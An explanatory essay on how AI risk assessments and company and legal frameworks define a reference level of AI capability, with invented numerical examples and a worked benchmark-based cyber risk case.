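# Fixing the "state of the art" in AI risk assessments: how a reference level of capability is set, dated and overtaken

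## Why a risk assessment needs a stated level of AI capability

In an AI risk assessment, analysts work out what harm AI systems could cause and how likely that harm is. Companies assess their own models before release, while governments and independent research groups assess the field as a whole. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) builds on ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A hazard is the source of a risk. For AI the hazard is often a capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software, and analysts can't estimate the probability or severity of harm from a capability until someone describes how it could lead to that harm.

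AI systems change quickly, so an assessor has to say how capable they assume the AI to be. This assumed capability is the reference level, and the reference date is the date on which real systems had it. Many assessments use the "state of the art" as their reference level, meaning the best capability that any system counted in the assessment had demonstrated by the reference date.

### How analysts build an estimate

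The starting point is a scenario, a concrete route from hazard to harm: a criminal group of a certain skill uses a certain method against a certain kind of victim. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply three quantities for each scenario: how often somebody sets the chain of events in motion, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. For deliberate misuse they split the frequency in two, which gives:

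expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

An analyst needs the split to tell whether AI is drawing in people who would not otherwise have attacked or letting existing attackers work faster.

The probability of success is itself a product of several probabilities, because an attack usually has several steps and, in the simplest version of the model, the attacker must succeed at all of them. In a hypothetical five-step attack, if attackers have a 60% chance of getting through each step once they reach it, about 8% of attacks succeed. If the chance at each step rises to 70%, the overall success rate more than doubles, to about 17%.

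In a full model, experts supply a range for each input, and a computer draws many combinations from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. The formula still simplifies reality. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack as its chance of success rose, but their model does not measure that link.

All four factors can change with the AI that attackers have. An assessment can therefore only put a value on "the risk from AI" for a stated level of capability, just as a car's stopping distance can only be calculated for a given speed.

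### Three levels and an invented example

Assessors commonly calculate risk at more than one level of AI capability. The no-AI baseline is the risk in a world where AI gives attackers no meaningful help, and a second level is the risk with the current state of the art. Some assessors add a hypothetical system that solves all or nearly all of the tasks in a test, which researchers call saturating the test. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares all three levels in nine models of cyberattack. The saturated level lets analysts consider a future system without guessing when it will arrive. However, once a real system solves every task, the test cannot show how much more capable later systems are.

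The figures below are invented, and they use the next real model in place of a saturated one.

| | No AI | Current best AI | Its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Damage per success | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Expected damage per year | $10m | $18.5m | $32.4m |

The successor raises expected damage by a factor of 3.2 compared with a world without AI, but by a factor of only 1.75 compared with its predecessor. Both ratios are correct, so a company that reported the lower one and a critic who reported the higher one would not disagree about the facts.

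Such a change is called uplift, meaning the change in what people can do, or in the resulting risk, when they have a given AI system rather than a stated alternative. The choice of alternative can even change the explanation for why the risk rose. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues distinguish "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks, from "efficacy uplift", an increase in the chance that an attack succeeds. Compared with no AI, the invented successor multiplies both the number of attacks and their success rate by 1.8. Compared with its predecessor, it multiplies the number of attacks by 1.36 and their success rate by 1.29, so more of the change now seems to come from volume.

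*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage can stand for very different numbers of deaths. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, since heart attacks kill far more people. This is sound advice, but an absolute increase still depends on the comparison point. The successor adds $22.4m compared with no AI and $13.9m compared with its predecessor. Assessments should therefore publish the totals for all three cases (no AI, the predecessor and the successor), so that readers can work out any difference or ratio themselves. If they are given only "1.75 times", they cannot tell whether the stakes are in thousands or in billions.

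### Frozen and moving references

A frozen reference is a comparison point tied to a fixed date or period, such as the tools people had in 2023. A moving reference, such as "the most advanced models available", changes as new systems appear. Alaga and Chen make nearly the same distinction in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), where the "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI and the "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

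The case for a moving reference starts with a company that is about to release a model and wants to know how much risk the release would add. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, adds very little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds a commercial argument, warning that a standard fixed at one point in time could handicap development if other actors proceed with weaker safeguards.

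Risk can accumulate when each new AI is compared only with the best one already available. Suppose a rule allowed any release that at most doubled the risk relative to that AI. In the invented example, the current best AI passes when it first appears, at 1.85 times the no-AI figure, and its successor passes at 1.75 times the current best AI's figure. Expected damage is by then more than three times the no-AI figure. The rule sets no limit on the total increase, so five releases that each doubled the risk would all pass, and together they would multiply it by 32. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual version "risk creep".

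A moving reference does not have to let risk creep upward. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a concept from European transport regulation known by its French acronym GAMAB, "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That reference also moves, but if everyone obeys the rule, it can only stay where it is or become safer. Risk creeps upward in the AI case because each comparison allows some increase over the last one.

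A fixed reference becomes harder to estimate as time passes. For their no-AI baseline, Murray and colleagues relied mostly on statistics from roughly the previous two to three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI. An analyst who repeats the exercise later must either use older data, from a time when victims and defences were different, or subtract the effect of AI from current figures, which requires already knowing that effect.

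### What a complete specification must fix

"Current best AI" in the table above is still only a label. To make it a specification an assessor has to fix five things:

- which systems count
- who has access to them
- how testers examine them
- on what measure
- at what date

The choice of systems is not obvious, because the best model on public sale, the best open-weight model and the best model that a company is still testing internally may be three different systems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that an assessor who uses "risk with current AI" as the baseline still has to decide whether that includes the company's own existing systems or only those of its competitors.

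The capability a person can access depends on their skill and on the model's safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds for often leaving unclear whether they refer to a model's raw capability or to what particular users can do with it. A model that can automate an attack on a well-defended target for an expert may be unable to do so for a novice, so an organisation that tests only with novices in mind may underestimate the risk. Similarly, someone who has removed a model's refusals has more capability available than someone who has not.

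Testers draw the best performance out of a model through capability elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, software and computing budget they use and the number of attempts they allow. Researchers write pass@k for the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. If a system has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 20%, ten attempts give 89%. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say a model "can solve" a task only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. A system with a 20% chance per attempt falls far short of that standard, but it will very probably solve the task for anyone who can make ten attempts and recognise a success. Whether an assessor should count the task as within reach depends on the scenario, because an attacker who would be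 exposed by a single failure does not get ten attempts.

Researchers can measure AI capability with benchmarks or uplift studies. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Its result is usually a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity that gives indirect evidence for some factor in the risk model, such as the success rate of an attack. An uplift study is more direct. It compares how people do a task with and without AI, so it also has to define what "without AI" means. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, assessments of biological, chemical and cyber risks typically compare a model's output with what people can find by searching the internet, but a comparison with other available language models may suit some purposes better. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks for their own work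 partly because evidence from uplift studies concerns one model and quickly becomes obsolete, although estimating harm from a benchmark score takes more steps of inference.

The date is the simplest element, but it is easy to leave unclear. A report takes months to write and review, so "current" systems may mean those used in the last experiment rather than those on sale when the report appears.

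### Conditional estimates and dated claims

An assessor who has fixed a level of AI capability can make a conditional estimate, "At capability level X the risk is Y," or a dated claim, "Today's risk is Y." The dated claim includes the conditional estimate and adds the premise that the best AI the actors in the scenario can obtain today is at level X.

That premise stops being true when the relevant actors gain access to a more capable AI, which may be later than the day a company announces it. In the invented example, "expected damage is $18.5m a year" becomes false once attackers have the successor to the current best AI, even if nobody made a mistake. The estimate for the older level still stands, and a reader who knows that capability has advanced can use the next column of the table.

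Murray and colleagues ask experts conditional questions for this reason. They ask, for example, how likely a crime group would be to develop a given type of malware if a certain task were the hardest its language model could solve. The answer does not depend on whether such a model exists yet.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none of the models tested crossed the "yellow lines", or early-warning thresholds, for either cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research and development. It describes its own assessment as a snapshot that may quickly become outdated. A reader a year later also needs the scores behind the finding and the conditions of the tests to check whether newer models have passed the level at which it held.

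A conditional estimate can remain valid after its date, but not indefinitely, because things other than AI capability also change. Suppose defenders in the invented example improve their systems and the success rate with the current best AI drops from 7% to 4%. Expected damage then falls from $18.5m to about $10.6m, even though the AI is the same. Murray and colleagues left new defensive measures out of their first cyber models because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They expect to keep revising or replacing the models as attackers, defenders and police adapt to one another.

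## How laws and company safety frameworks word the reference

Legislators and AI companies have to word a reference level before they know which models it will apply to. Some have tied it to the most advanced models at the time and others to a named year, and OpenAI has done both in one document.

### "The most advanced models"

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model enters that class mainly by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition contains no date, score or task, so anyone who applies it has to find out what the leading models can do at the time and compare the model with them.

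Taken literally, the definition means that a model that matched the leading models in 2024 would lose its high-impact capabilities once better models appeared, even though it could still do everything it did before. The word "recorded" may allow another reading, in which a model qualifies permanently once it reaches a level that the leading models had at some earlier time. That reading makes more sense for a law about danger, but it requires a reference date, which the definition doesn't give.

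Governments used similar words at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Their declaration described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, along with some narrower ones, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". "Today" could mean the day of the summit, which would fix the frontier at roughly the level of GPT-4, a level many models have since passed, or it could mean the day somebody reads the text, in which case the frontier moves. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024, omit "today's" but keep "the most advanced models", which suggests that the frontier moves.

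A safety policy can keep its reference frontier fixed by specifying a date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does this in a template policy for developers that are behind the leaders. A developer using the template takes lighter measures while its models remain behind the general capabilities of the early-2024 frontier and score well below both the frontier models of that time and human experts on inexpensive benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. METR offers early 2024 only as an example. With a fixed date, a developer loses the lighter treatment as soon as its models catch up with the frontier of that date. If the template used the current frontier instead, a developer that stayed a year behind the leaders could keep the lighter treatment indefinitely, however capable its models became.

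### Computing power as a fixed proxy

Article 51 of the EU Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs). A developer can calculate this figure without running capability tests, and it doesn't depend on what competitors are doing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls compute thresholds the most straightforward kind to measure, but warns that more compute doesn't always mean more risk.

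A fixed compute threshold corresponds to different levels of capability over time. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 1.1 × 10^24, and the new model would fall far below a 10^25 threshold. If the leading developers also tripled their compute each year, they would by then be training at nine times their original scale, and the threshold would still cover models well behind theirs.

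The Act has a remedy for each problem. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also amend the threshold to reflect the state of the art. All of these remedies require somebody to judge capability or risk directly, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

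Legislators also set different compute thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold but is not a "frontier model" in California.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a mixed approach, in which developers use compute only to select models for a closer look. They would then compare each of those models with a reference model on benchmarks to see whether it represents a material change in general capability relevant to the risk. Compute is a crude measure, so limiting it to this first step is sensible. But the result depends on the reference model, and a developer that replaced it after every release would be back to comparing each model with its immediate predecessor.

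OpenAI has proposed a proxy that is closer to capability because it measures something the trained model does. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values would be hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more capable through better reasoning without exceeding the perplexity limit. InfoCom also reports that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published.

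### OpenAI's tools of 2021 and researchers of 2024

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each category of risk it tracks. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI measures this assistance against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". People had search engines in 2021 but not ChatGPT, so the baseline is roughly a no-AI one.

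The year also appears in OpenAI's criteria for deciding which risks to track. One of the five is that the risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody can "currently" bring about the outcome, at the same scale and cost, with "existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)" and without frontier AI. "Currently" and "existing" refer to the present, while the example in brackets refers to 2021. The difference matters if ordinary tools have improved since then. If better laboratory kits let people do something in 2026 that they couldn't do in 2021, the outcome is net new compared with what was possible in 2021, but not compared with what is possible now.

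OpenAI measures AI self-improvement against a 2024 baseline. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. One way to reach Critical is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from the model o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A fixed baseline is useful because researchers who already work with AI every day may notice only a small gain from each new model, and a comparison with the previous month would not show how much faster they had become in total.

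The cyber thresholds have no date. A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". What counts as reasonably hardened depends on how well defenders protect their systems at the time, so a model that crosses the threshold one year might fall short two years later if defenders have repaired the weaknesses it exploits. That would be fair, since the danger would have fallen, but testers have to agree on what a hardened target is. The Frontier Model Forum finds limited consensus on what counts as good security practice.

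On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The second of its three risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons repeats the 2021 baseline. The lowest tier includes models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", a comparison that has no date. A model can fit both tiers if it helps a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did but adds little to what anyone can now find in public. Always choosing the higher tier would solve this problem, but the definitions alone don't require it.

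Amazon's cyber threshold, as quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also gives no date for its baseline. It refers to "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". If those tools include released AI models, the baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a better one.

OpenAI's dated baselines may not last. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approach or cross the thresholds in it. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level.

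### Anthropic's past rate of progress

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, used a past period as the reference for one threshold, which covered AI that dramatically accelerates research. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed this threshold if the model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained in its change log that it meant the rate of advance. This condition is harder to meet if research has diminishing returns, because twice the research effort then yields less than twice the progress.

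Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, no longer includes the dates. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase. Anthropic sets the normal rate by considering both the progress it would expect and the fastest progress it has observed over at least three generations of models "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".

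Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a combined factor of nine. A year at double the rate therefore has to bring a factor of about 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

Version 3.4 therefore keeps the comparison with past progress but replaces the calendar years with a condition. This usefully excludes any AI-assisted progress made before the end of 2024, but it also means Anthropic must decide when AI's contribution became significant. If the company sets that date too late, the baseline includes years in which AI was already speeding up the work, and the threshold becomes harder to reach. Outsiders could check the old range, "2018 – 2024", although it was cruder.

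Anthropic has meanwhile added a date to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0 the threshold concerned AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, with no stated comparison. The company revised it in May, and in version 3.4 it covers AI with which a well-resourced team could do work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Anthropic's baseline thus includes GPT-4, while OpenAI's biological baseline predates ChatGPT. The two thresholds also concern different users and weapons, so one company's finding of "uplift" isn't directly comparable with the other's.

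Version 3.4 is also more precise about the date of Anthropic's own assessments. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report (the company's regular public account of its models' dangers) covered the models publicly available when it was published. It now covers those available on a stated "coverage date" at most 30 days before publication, and few assessments have a reference date this explicit.

### Comparing a new model with one already judged safe

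The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter lets a developer compare a new model with a single named "safe reference model". If the developer can treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" on a particular systemic risk, it does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk.

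The developer must foresee no materially different route to harm from the new model than from the reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

A reference model must have completed the full risk assessment and mitigation process, with an acceptable result, unless it was on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published. The developer must also know the model well, which rules out many competitors' models, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

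Like the GAMAB rule in European transport, this comparison allows no meaningful increase in risk. Small errors could still add up if model B passed by comparison with A, C by comparison with B, and so on. If each step involved an undetected 2% increase in risk, ten steps would raise it by about 22%. Requiring a full assessment of the reference model makes such a chain harder to build. The exception for older models is more lenient. It in effect freezes the reference at July 2025, on the assumption that the models already on sale were acceptable unless somebody had reason to think otherwise.

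### Small steps and artificial baselines

Risk creep can also happen in steps smaller than a doubling. Five releases that each raise the risk by 20% multiply it by 1.2^5, or about 2.5. A rule that capped total risk at 50% above the starting level would allow the first two releases, which bring the risk to 1.44 times that level, but would stop the third, which would bring it to 1.73 times.

A frozen reference prevents this, but it becomes more artificial each year. In an invented example, 5% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory project with the tools of 2021. Better equipment has since raised the figure to 7%, AI models already on the market have raised it further to 12%, and a new model would raise it to 13%.

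| Comparison point | Success without the new model | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 8 percentage points |
| Today's tools without AI | 7% | 6 percentage points |
| Today's tools with existing AI | 12% | 1 percentage point |

The comparison with 2021 counts two points that came from better equipment as an effect of AI. It also stops distinguishing between models, because a new model that added nothing would still appear to raise success by seven points. Once ordinary tools and older AI have improved enough since 2021, every new model crosses the threshold, even one weaker than the models people can already download. The eight points are a real increase in danger since 2021, and a government should want to know about them, but they are of very little use in deciding whether to allow this particular release.

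The middle row of the table avoids part of the problem by using a baseline that excludes AI and isn't tied to a year. California's law takes a similar approach to information. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The baseline can therefore rise as ordinary sources improve, without including AI. The rule can be hard to apply, though, because more and more public text comes from AI models and a tester may be unable to tell which text does.

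### When a rival has already released an equivalent

Defenders of the bottom row have a serious argument. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models with similar safeguards, and an attacker can use any of them. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker switches to another, so the risk barely falls, but the company's legitimate customers lose a useful product. Comparing the model with the tools of 2021 would greatly overstate how much withdrawing it could reduce the risk.

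Anthropic goes further and argues that holding back alone could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave this reason for abandoning its earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

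The marginal risk argument works for a company that cannot control what its rivals do, but all five companies can make it. If they do, all five models stay on sale, and no company counts the risk they create together as its own contribution. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may be unavoidable for Anthropic, but the five companies acting together could avoid them, as could a government that regulates them all. A regulator therefore has good reason to measure the total risk against a frozen reference, even when a single company has good reason to measure only the risk its own model adds.

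OpenAI's framework partly separates the two questions. It uses the 2021 baseline to decide whether a model has a dangerous biological capability, but the safeguards it requires can depend on competitors. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

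The last condition prevents a complete race to the bottom, since OpenAI can never go below its rival's level of protection, though it can drop to just above it. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI accepts that the rival's release may already have raised the baseline significantly. An adjustment that adds little to this higher baseline can pass even if total risk is now far above its original level.

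Anthropic's policy emphasizes disclosure and approval. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from the industry as a whole. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly on the argument that its own models add little to it, it must set out how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

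To apply any of these clauses, a developer must know what competitors have built and how well they protect it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Public tests can show that a rival's model is equally capable, but they reveal much less about the monitoring and security behind it. A developer that relaxes its safeguards because an equivalent model is available may be wrong about how easily an attacker could use that model.

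## Turning benchmark scores into a reference level: a worked case

Legislators and companies can leave "state of the art" as a phrase, but an analyst calculating a risk has to turn it into an input. For their cyber report of December 2025, Murray and colleagues picked one task from each of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They assumed that, on each benchmark, the best AI at the time could solve the chosen task and every easier one. Their appendix shows enough of the working for readers to repeat it with other inputs.

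Murray and several of his co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. Their nine risk models range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the top cyber unit of a leading state. For each model they estimate annual losses at three levels of AI capability:

| Level | What attackers have | Hardest Cybench task solved | Hardest BountyBench task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
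| Baseline | No AI, or AI of negligible help | None | None |
| State of the art | The best current AI | Labyrinth Linguist (19th of 42) | Paddle (14th of 47) |
| Saturated | An AI that has mastered both benchmarks | Randsubware (38th of 42) | PyTorch (47th of 47) |

Four Cybench tasks rank above Randsubware, so an AI could reach the "saturated" level on that benchmark by solving 38 of the 42 tasks, or about 90%.

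At the two higher levels, attackers have unrestricted use of the AI because they have bypassed its safeguards or modified an open-weight model. The reference level therefore describes what the AI can do rather than what a typical criminal can get out of it. Murray and colleagues could have multiplied the risk by the probability that an attacker gains such access, but they left this factor out because even the leading models were vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). They expect the factor to matter more as safeguards improve.

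### Choosing the benchmarks

Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and looked for five properties:

- It contains tasks beyond the reach of current AI.
- Other researchers have validated it and consider it credible.
- Its tasks resemble steps in a real attack.
- Its scoring is fixed.
- Analysts can rank its tasks by difficulty.

Fixed scoring matters because the experts attach their risk estimates to particular results. If a benchmark scored models by their rank among competitors, a model's score would fall whenever a better one appeared, and the score an estimate was attached to would no longer indicate the same level of capability.

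Most of the candidate benchmarks failed because they used multiple-choice questions, which don't resemble an attack, or relied on a language model to grade the answers. For their first set of results, Murray and colleagues used only Cybench and BountyBench.

Cybench consists of "capture the flag" exercises, in which competitors break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The exercises cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics and exploiting software flaws. The paper that introduced Cybench lists 40 tasks, but its online repository contains 42, and Murray and colleagues rank all 42.

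BountyBench uses real flaws from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security problems. Testers can ask a model to detect a flaw, exploit it or patch it. Murray and colleagues use the detection results because detection is the hardest of these tasks and the most relevant to their scenarios.

They assign each uncertain factor in a risk model to one of the benchmarks. In their most detailed example, criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files until the victim pays. BountyBench informs the estimates for breaking in, running malicious code and gaining higher privileges on the network, along with the number of groups and how often they attack. Cybench informs the estimates for moving between machines, encrypting files, negotiating the ransom and the cost to the victim.

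Some of these pairings are weak. Skill at cryptography puzzles is poor evidence of skill at extortion, and Murray and colleagues admit that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiations. They chose Cybench because they thought better encryption might strengthen the attackers' position. Many of the human experts who met to discuss this step found it hard to generalise from the benchmark to a negotiation. A reference level built this way is therefore more informative about the technical steps of an attack than about dealing with the victim.

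### Ranking the tasks by difficulty

The method reduces an AI's ability on each benchmark to the hardest task it can solve, which requires ranking the tasks by difficulty. Cybench includes a suitable measure, the first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to complete a task. This is a rough guide because a tedious task can take a long time without being difficult, and the fastest team's time may not reflect how an average team would do.

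BountyBench has no equivalent. Murray and colleagues found that measures such as the size of the reward for a flaw did not track difficulty reliably. Instead, they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, using a procedure described in their methodology paper. The model gives each task a difficulty score, estimates how long a human would need, repeatedly removes the easiest remaining task and, separately, repeatedly removes the hardest.

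The analysts then combine the four lists with a Borda count, a voting method that awards points according to position. If the lists run from easiest to hardest and each task earns points equal to its position, a task that comes 10th, 12th, 14th and 20th gets 56 points and ranks as harder than a task with 50. A cybersecurity expert also ranked a subset of the tasks so that the analysts could compare the two rankings.

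Combining the four lists evens out random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the language model makes in all of them. If the model consistently underestimates how hard it is to find a certain type of flaw, every list will place those tasks too low. The expert's check can catch such mistakes, although it covers only some of the tasks.

A harder task is also not necessarily more useful to an attacker. In discussion, some experts thought that a task involving Gunicorn, a web server, might be more relevant to breaking into a company than some later tasks. When Murray and colleagues asked a language model to estimate risk, it sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task. They suggest that it may have been responding to the task's relevance, or that its estimates may have reflected difficulty more accurately than their ranking. The human experts' estimates rose more steadily, but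 they saw all the task descriptions at once, which may have encouraged them to raise their estimate with each task.

### How one task changes the estimated risk

Each risk model is a Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities through conditional probabilities. The two benchmark results are at its root, each expressed as the hardest task the AI can solve. The other quantities, including the number of attackers, their chance of success at each step and the damage they cause, depend on these results.

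Experts link each task to each factor by estimating what the factor would be given an AI that can solve that task and all easier ones. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The ransomware model has ten factors to estimate for five tasks each, so every human expert had to give 50 such answers in each round. To keep the number down, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

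To calculate the risk at the state of the art, the analysts set the probability of one task on each benchmark to 100% in the network and all the others to 0%. The network then uses the experts' answers for those two tasks to produce a spread of possible losses.

The chosen task must be one the experts have considered. Murray and colleagues selected ten tasks from each benchmark, but the human experts, who had limited time, considered only five. If an AI's level falls between two of the selected tasks, the analysts round down to the easier one.

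The network can also accept a spread of probabilities, such as 50% on each of two tasks, to represent uncertainty about how capable the AI is or attackers who use different AIs. The state-of-the-art calculation assigns 100% probability to one task per benchmark, so the published ranges reflect the experts' uncertainty about the effects of an AI at that level, but not about the level itself.

### The BountyBench calculation

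The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of came from OpenAI's o3 at its "high" setting, using Codex CLI, a tool that lets a model write and run code from a command line. The model detected five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 by difficulty. These were not the five easiest tasks, so the analysts needed a rule for converting them into a single position in the difficulty ranking.

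The analysts first add the ranks of the solved tasks, which gives 113. They then add the ranks from the bottom of the list, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, and stop before the total exceeds 113. The total is 105 at task 14 and would be 120 at task 15, so they assume that the AI can solve task 14, which involves a flaw in the machine-learning software PaddlePaddle. In general, the level is the largest n for which n(n + 1)/2 is no greater than the sum of the solved ranks.

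The table shows how small changes to the list of solved tasks affect the rule's result. The last column gives the task that would enter the network if AI-generated estimates were used, since these cover all ten selected tasks.

| Tasks solved | Sum of ranks | Level | Task entered in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 29, 35, 41 (actual result) | 113 | 14 | Paddle (14th) |
| The same without 41 | 72 | 11 | Agentscope (3rd) |
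| The same without 3 and 5 | 105 | 14 | Paddle (14th) |
| The same with 47 added | 160 | 17 | LibreChat (16th) |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 | 5 | Agentscope (3rd) |

Without task 41, the level falls by only three places. But none of the ten selected tasks lies between 3 and 14, so the network would use the estimates for Agentscope, one of the easiest tasks on the benchmark.

That loss could easily have happened. The network is meant to represent what an AI can do in a single attempt, but the o3 result is a pass@3 score, and o3 may not have solved task 41 on its first try. Murray and colleagues say that using pass@3 slightly overestimates the AI's capability. That may well be right, but losing a single hard task could still change the evidence a lot.

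Adding task 47 has much less effect. It is the hardest task on the benchmark and defines saturation, yet an AI that solved it along with the original five would rise only from 14 to 17. To reach 47, the AI would have to solve every task.

In the third row, an AI that solved only tasks 29, 35 and 41 would still be at level 14. In their answers for that level, the experts assumed that the AI could solve all of the first fourteen tasks, but this one would have solved none of them.

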